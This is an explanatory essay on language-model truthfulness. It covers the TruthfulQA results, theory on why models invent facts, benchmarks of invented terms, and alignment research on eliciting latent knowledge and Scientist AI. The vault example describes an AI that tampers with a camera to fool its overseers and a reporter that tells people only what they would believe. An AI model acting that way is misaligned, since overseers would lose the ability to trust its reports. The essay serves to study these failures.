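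TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat human falsehoods. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested the first batch on GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them. A claim that is true only within a tradition, such as astrology, counts as false. "I don't know" counts as truthful, so they also recorded whether answers were informative.

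| | Best model (GPT-3, 175 billion parameters) | Human with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| True (%) | 58 | 94 |
| True and informative (%) | 21 | 87 |
| False and informative (%) | 42 | 6 |

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 per cent less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless description of mirrors, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. But larger models did better on questions that had the same wording and involved no misconception, which supports the explanation that they had learned people's errors. It also counts against the possibility that the original questions, which were selected partly using GPT-3, exploited some other weakness of large models, such as trouble with odd wording.

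The trend has since reversed. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Truthfulness now seems to improve with size even in models that have only been pretrained. These models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so training after pretraining evidently accounts for much of the improvement.

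It is less obvious why pure imitation should become more truthful with size. Amin (2026) compared 63 pretrained models in *Lying Is Just a Phase*. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as models grew, then rose again beyond a size that ranged from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters. Most families contain only a few models, so the individual turning points are very uncertain. Phi and Qwen3, whose developers selected the training text more carefully, showed no decline. One possible explanation for the later rise is that a larger model infers more about who is writing. Many writers who mention the mirror superstition call it a superstition, and a model that recognises such a writer's text will continue it correctly.

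High scores on TruthfulQA may also exaggerate how truthful a model is. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six superficial features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy without seeing the questions. The number of negations was the most useful feature, presumably because the right response to a misconception is so often "no". A model that has learned to deny whatever sounds like a myth would therefore do well. Namjoo and colleagues released a reduced set of 476 questions in which this pattern is almost absent.

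Newer or less famous misconceptions are a harder test. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated false claims then circulating online, sometimes after Full Fact had written about them. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people with three chatbots on 28 statements about autism. People were wrong 36.2 per cent of the time and the chatbots 44.8 per cent. One of the chatbots was GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so the average is weak evidence about the newest systems. Nearly a fifth of the people were close to someone with autism, which may have helped them.

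The chatbots did better than people on myths that scientists have often debunked, such as the claim that screens cause autism. One would expect this from systems that learned from text, because how well they resist a misconception depends partly on how often writers have corrected it.

### Invented facts

Ruth knows her sister's birthday and always answers with the date. Suppose her imitator has no information about it. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it gives the right one a probability of 1/365 and scores log(1/365), or −5.90. If it instead says "I don't know" 90 per cent of the time and spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over the dates, it scores log(0.1/365), or −8.20. Ruth never says "I don't know", so the imitator gets a better log score by never saying it either, even though it will then name the wrong date 364 times out of 365.

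Adversarial training has the same effect. A distinguisher can easily learn that Ruth never says "I don't know" about her sister, but without information about the sister's birthday, it can't tell a wrong date from the right one.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can make this a habit. Training on the question paired with Ruth's answer makes that date more probable, but it can also make the model more likely to answer any birthday question with a definite date. Only the habit carries over to people who weren't in the examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts made the model invent answers less often at first and more often later.

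Demonstrations can also teach a model to withhold facts. If Ruth answers a chemistry question with "I don't know" when the model could have answered it, the model learns to claim ignorance when it has the answer. To avoid both faults, she would have to know which facts the model has learned before writing each answer.

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if every training text is true. Their proof compares writing an answer with the easier job of judging one:

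1. Make a test in which half the answers are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors.
2. Turn the language model into a judge by accepting an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
3. Count the judge's mistakes. If the judge rejects valid answers or accepts errors, the model has given too little probability to the truth or too much to falsehoods.

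The result is

share of false answers ≥ 2 · (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, compares the total probability of the accepted answers under the model with their total probability in the training text. It is small in a model that imitates the text well.

For the sister's birthday there are 364 errors and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". An imitator that spreads its probability evenly over the dates gives each one 1/365, slightly less than 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. The judge is then wrong about every valid example and right about every error, so its error rate is one half. The imitator's δ is zero, so its share of false answers must be at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it fails to imitate Ruth, who never gives that answer,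 so its δ is 1.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a well-calibrated model's share of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that occur only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

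Kalai and colleagues emphasise that a system doesn't have to invent facts. One could build a program that looks up answers in a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. They blame the persistence of invention after pretraining on the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With confidence c, answering then earns

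c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is above t. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs nine points.

Some tests now penalise wrong answers, and models have improved on them quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, in November 2025, the best models scored just above 0, so they were right only slightly more often than wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the ranking with a score of 67 and answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, it gets about 12 per cent wrong, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

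Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any explanation of such a term is an invention. These are the percentages of questions about invented terms for which models failed to decline:

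| | "Does X exist?" | "What does X mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 33.3 | 87.3 |

Qwen's result is partly due to general caution, since it also declines more questions about real things. Specialist training had mixed effects. A legal model and one of two medical models declined less often than the general models they came from, while the other medical model declined far more often. Searching the web often helps, since a search for an invented term finds nothing. But models behaved in much the same way with rare real terms, and for those a search may find just enough to encourage the model to make something up.

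### Withheld knowledge

Most of these models deny that a term exists when asked directly, but often explain what it means when the question assumes it exists. They seem to have the relevant information but not use it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Minerva-7B, a small language model. The test used 25 facts, each with a matching falsehood asserted in five ways. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly, mostly when the question presupposed the falsehood, but answered all 20 control questions with true premises correctly. People often leave false premises uncorrected too, so the model may have learned this from them, although it may also just have failed to recall the fact.

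In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a system that has much more information than the people who question it. Their example is an AI system that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond. The system contains a *predictor*, which takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches through many sequences, and people judge the predicted videos. Some sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it.

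To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases they can understand, where a weaker AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

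Training could produce a *direct translator*, which finds the diamond in the predictor's model of the world and reports where it is. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

| | Diamond safe | Obvious theft | Theft hidden by a false picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond there? | yes | no | no |
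| Human's label | yes | no | yes |
| Direct translator | yes | no | no |
| Human simulator | yes | no | yes |

If the training data contain only the first two columns of cases, both reporters get every answer right, so no one can tell from their scores which one training has produced. If the data also include hidden thefts with human labels, the human simulator gets a perfect score, while the direct translator is marked wrong for truthfully reporting those thefts. More labels of the same kind can't help, because people label each case according to what they believe happened.

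For anyone training a human-imitator, the human simulator is exactly the intended result. The direct translator is the worse imitator.

Training might still produce the direct translator. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and translating that into words may be simpler than simulating a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible but wanted a method that would work even if it were false.

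### Attempts to get the truth out

Christiano and colleagues tested proposals by looking for any conceivable case in which they would fail. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Since the operator knows about the trick, some labels will contradict what an observer would believe. But a human simulator could instead simulate a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would then pass training but still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

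The next proposal is to have AI assistants teach people that physics. This may take too long. Training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less compute than training one that can also explain why, and if so, the predictor would stay ahead of what people could learn with a similar amount of compute. A third proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions. But the best predictive model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people couldn't use it to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues also considered ways of making training favour honest reporters when the data don't, and found these insufficient as well.

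The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas. One group of proposals, described in its *ELK prize results*, compared pairs of worlds that produce the same video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, so one can reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward by responding to any difference between the worlds, even one unrelated to the diamond.

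Another approach looks at how the predictor reached its prediction. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes trying to distinguish cases where the predictor predicts that the video will show a diamond because the diamond is there from cases where it predicts this because someone will have tampered with the camera. If the predictor reached that prediction in a different way than it normally does, that would be a warning.

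This remains a hope. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner". The centre now concentrates on estimating how a network behaves from its parameters, without relying on sample outputs. It hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if no test has triggered such behaviour. One of its best results is a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of network on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does, which is still far from being able to find out from a large predictor where the diamond is.

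Some evidence suggests that less ambitious methods help with present models. Amin studied models that became less truthful with size, and reports that adding a fixed "truth direction" to their internal activity corrected 60 per cent of their wrong outputs. But finding such a direction presumably requires statements that people already know to be true or false, and a direction that separates the two might equally represent what people believe.

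### Is a human mistake safer?

One can argue that a human mistake is still better than an answer that a machine presents as true. People have long experience of each other's mistakes. An owner who knows that Ruth is careless with accounts can hire an auditor, and professions have designed second opinions and inspections to catch the errors their members usually make. If a system instead reports that the company is insolvent, and nobody can follow its reasoning, the owner can only trust or ignore it. Its errors may be ones that no auditor would think to check for. Training the system to convince people would not solve this, because fallible judges in experiments have rewarded answers that only look right.

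This argument is strongest for a faithful copy of one well-known person. A model trained on millions of writers has no single set of mistakes for users to learn. The argument also doesn't cover invented facts. If a copy of Ruth made up her sister's birthday, nobody who knows Ruth would think to check it, because she would never get it wrong herself.

Christiano and colleagues focus on a different use, in which people rely on the answers to control a more capable system. A human simulator gives the vault's owners only the conclusions they would have drawn from the video themselves. It may save them time, but it can't reveal a theft they would have missed.

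A human simulator can also encourage the theft. Suppose the vault's AI chooses between two plans by the probability that the reporter will say the diamond is safe. Guarding the diamond properly keeps it in place 98 per cent of the time, while sending the camera a false picture looks convincing 99.9 per cent of the time. If the reporter is a human simulator, guarding scores 0.98 and the false picture scores 0.999, so the AI sends the false picture. A direct translator would give the false picture a score close to zero.

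The right assessment therefore depends largely on whether something is searching for the cases in which people are fooled. An imitator that gives advice repeats Ruth's errors about as often as she makes them, so it could be a perfectly acceptable adviser. The same imitator could be useless as a guard for the vault, because the search there picks out those errors, and even a very rare one can decide which plan the AI carries out.

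### Treating what people say as evidence

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI* that would explain human statements instead of imitating them. They want to separate two questions that imitation conflates: what people say and what is true. The system's world model would generate theories that could explain the observed data, and its inference machine would use these theories to calculate the probability that a given claim is true.

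Consider the false belief, also in TruthfulQA, that coughing can stop a heart attack. Suppose the system starts with a probability of 5 per cent that it works. Many websites recommend it, which would be 90 per cent likely if it worked and 30 per cent likely if it were merely an attractive myth. The probability rises to

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14.

The system might then learn that cardiologists advise against coughing. If it puts the probability of such advice at 2 per cent when coughing works and 90 per cent when it doesn't, its probability that coughing works falls to about 0.3 per cent. An imitator of the websites would still recommend coughing as often as they do.

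The same system could also predict what people will say. Asked about the accounts with the hidden debt, it might give a 95 per cent probability that Ruth calls the company sound and a 2 per cent probability that it is sound. An owner who saw both figures would know that Ruth had probably missed something.

Bengio and colleagues intend the system to have no goals in the world. Its training objective doesn't depend on the effects of its answers, and it can make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so it gains nothing by making them come true. They suggest using it to help scientists, support research on safer AI, and act as a guardrail that blocks another system's proposed action if it calculates that the probability of harm is too high. They expect it to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution.

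The main difficulty in the vault example is that, to calculate the probability that the diamond is there, the system needs something in its theories that means "the diamond is there". Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be interpretable, as human scientific theories tend to be. Christiano and colleagues objected that the best predictive model may not use human concepts at all. If people then label examples to link the model's concepts to words, they may link "the diamond is there" to the model's concept of what people believe about the diamond, rather than whether it is there. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't test whether a trained system can avoid this.

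### Choosing whose words to predict

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and four co-authors ask what one could safely do with a predictor without solving this problem. They treat a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into training data. The model treats a prompt as text that exists, and to continue it, the model has to infer what kind of world would have produced that text. For example, one could give it the beginning of a research project and ask it to predict the results a year later.

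This suggests a way to get truer answers from an imitator. To learn about heart attacks, one can ask it for the next paragraph of a carefully checked medical textbook instead of asking what people say about them. The model still predicts what a human would write, but that human is likely to be right.

Lin and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3 give limited early evidence of how well this works. They tried several prompts, including one that encouraged truthful answers and one that encouraged false ones. The prompts had a large effect on how often the model avoided falsehoods, but not on how often its answers were both true and informative. Prompting evidently made the model more cautious in its answers without getting much more knowledge out of it. Later models may respond better to prompting.

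A prompt can specify only what someone could observe. For example, it can specify that the camera shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is in the vault. The predictor may also infer the wrong cause of an observation. If the prompt states that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, the predictor might infer that he has gone home to his family, unless it has information that he grew up in the Bay Area.

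Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the model will predict text by another AI system, possibly a malicious one. Suppose someone asks for a future article that solves a very hard problem, and the model expects AI systems to write a tenth of all articles by then. If one in ten AI articles would solve the problem but only one in a thousand human articles would, the probability that an AI system wrote an article that solves it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0009), or about 92 per cent. The harder the problem, the more likely the model is to imitate an AI. An early date or the address of a trusted website would make a human author more likely, but the model only observes these details, and someone could have faked them.
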